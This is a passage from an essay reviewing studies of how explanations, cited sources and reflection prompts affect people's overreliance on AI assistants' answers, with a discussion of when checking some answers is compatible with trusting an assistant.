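The columns for right and wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than people in either of the other groups. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

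People accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones, whether they had the full article or the passages. The passages therefore saved time and made people somewhat more willing to reject answers, but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With explanations, the gap shrank to about 39 points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so people had good reason to take the explanation as an independent opinion. But the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, though it sometimes argued that a wrong answer was wrong. An AI that tried to find errors might have helped participants more.

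Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for an assistant that is wrong only 4 times in 100. If the rates in the table still applied, people with explanations would judge about 96% of answers correctly, and people with passages only 84%. Yet in 1,000 answers, people with explanations would miss 24 of the 40 errors, and those with passages only 8. People with passages would also reject about 152 right answers, but these rejections matter less if they lead people to look further instead of discarding the answer.

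*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others, also found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could also reduce overreliance. For example, an assistant might say that our user has 28 days to appeal a fine from 1 March, then add that she must appeal by 15 March. She could notice that something was wrong without knowing the rule, but many wrong answers contain no inconsistencies.

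These results seem to conflict with Cohen and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people correct errors on law-school admission questions. This may be because people could test those arguments without outside evidence, whereas an explanation of why an appeal deadline is 28 days mostly adds more claims to look up.

A source helps only if it is relevant and the user opens it. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more when they included references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but usually lost that trust after checking the references. For users who never open the links, the links may only make every answer more convincing.

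### Prompts that force reflection

Software can also make people stop and think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

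People who looked for assumptions gave more accurate feedback and overlooked fewer errors than those who considered what might change. But they didn't differ significantly on either measure from people who had no prompt, so these comparisons don't fully support the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". People also found the prompt to consider what might change more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to how well they did.

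A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. It associated the assumptions prompt with significantly lower accuracy than no prompt, although the group given that prompt had the highest accuracy before adjustment. It also estimated higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, although raw accuracy on those tasks was lower. One possible explanation is that the analysis reversed the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the experiment doesn't establish that either prompt helps people find errors.

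The assumptions prompt made people more likely to change their rating of whether the AI's work was ready to use, though this difference also lost statistical significance after adjustment. A changed rating is useful only if the new one is better. Of the aids in these recent experiments, clickable sources have the best evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether someone who checks can still trust

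Ferrario and Loi hold that trust is reliance with little or no monitoring. If they are right, our user seems to trust the assistant less each time she checks an answer. But trust can be limited to a subject, so if she checks only its answers about legal deadlines, she can still trust it about film trivia.

Her behavior is harder to describe if the stakes alone determine when she checks. One of Ryser's respondents wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because higher stakes change how much accuracy the person needs, not how accurate the answer is. Our user can believe that two answers are equally likely to be right and check only the one that could cost her \$10,000, so the check doesn't show that she thinks less of the assistant.

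She can therefore trust an assistant and still check some of its answers, as long as she stops monitoring the rest. A settled policy makes this easier. If she has decided to look up only legal deadlines, she doesn't have to question an answer about a film to decide whether to check it. If she considers each answer separately, she may be monitoring all of them even if she checks very few.

Trust of this kind can look just like complacency, since in both cases the person accepts answers without checking them. One difference is whether she has good reason not to check. The students in Skitka's study mostly had no such reason, because they thought the aid was wrong almost one time in five and had accurate instruments in front of them. Our user may have a good reason if an independent test covered questions like hers and little is at stake.

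She also needs a way to find out if the assistant gets worse, and her own checks may not be enough. Suppose she checks 50 answers at random, never misses an error, and decides to stop trusting the assistant if she finds five or more errors. If the error rate is still 4 in 100, she has about a 5% chance of wrongly giving up on it. If the rate has risen to 10 in 100, she has only a 57% chance of noticing. A certifier who tested 1,000 similar answers would almost always detect the change. She can reasonably leave most answers unchecked if someone else keeps testing the assistant and tells her when the results change.
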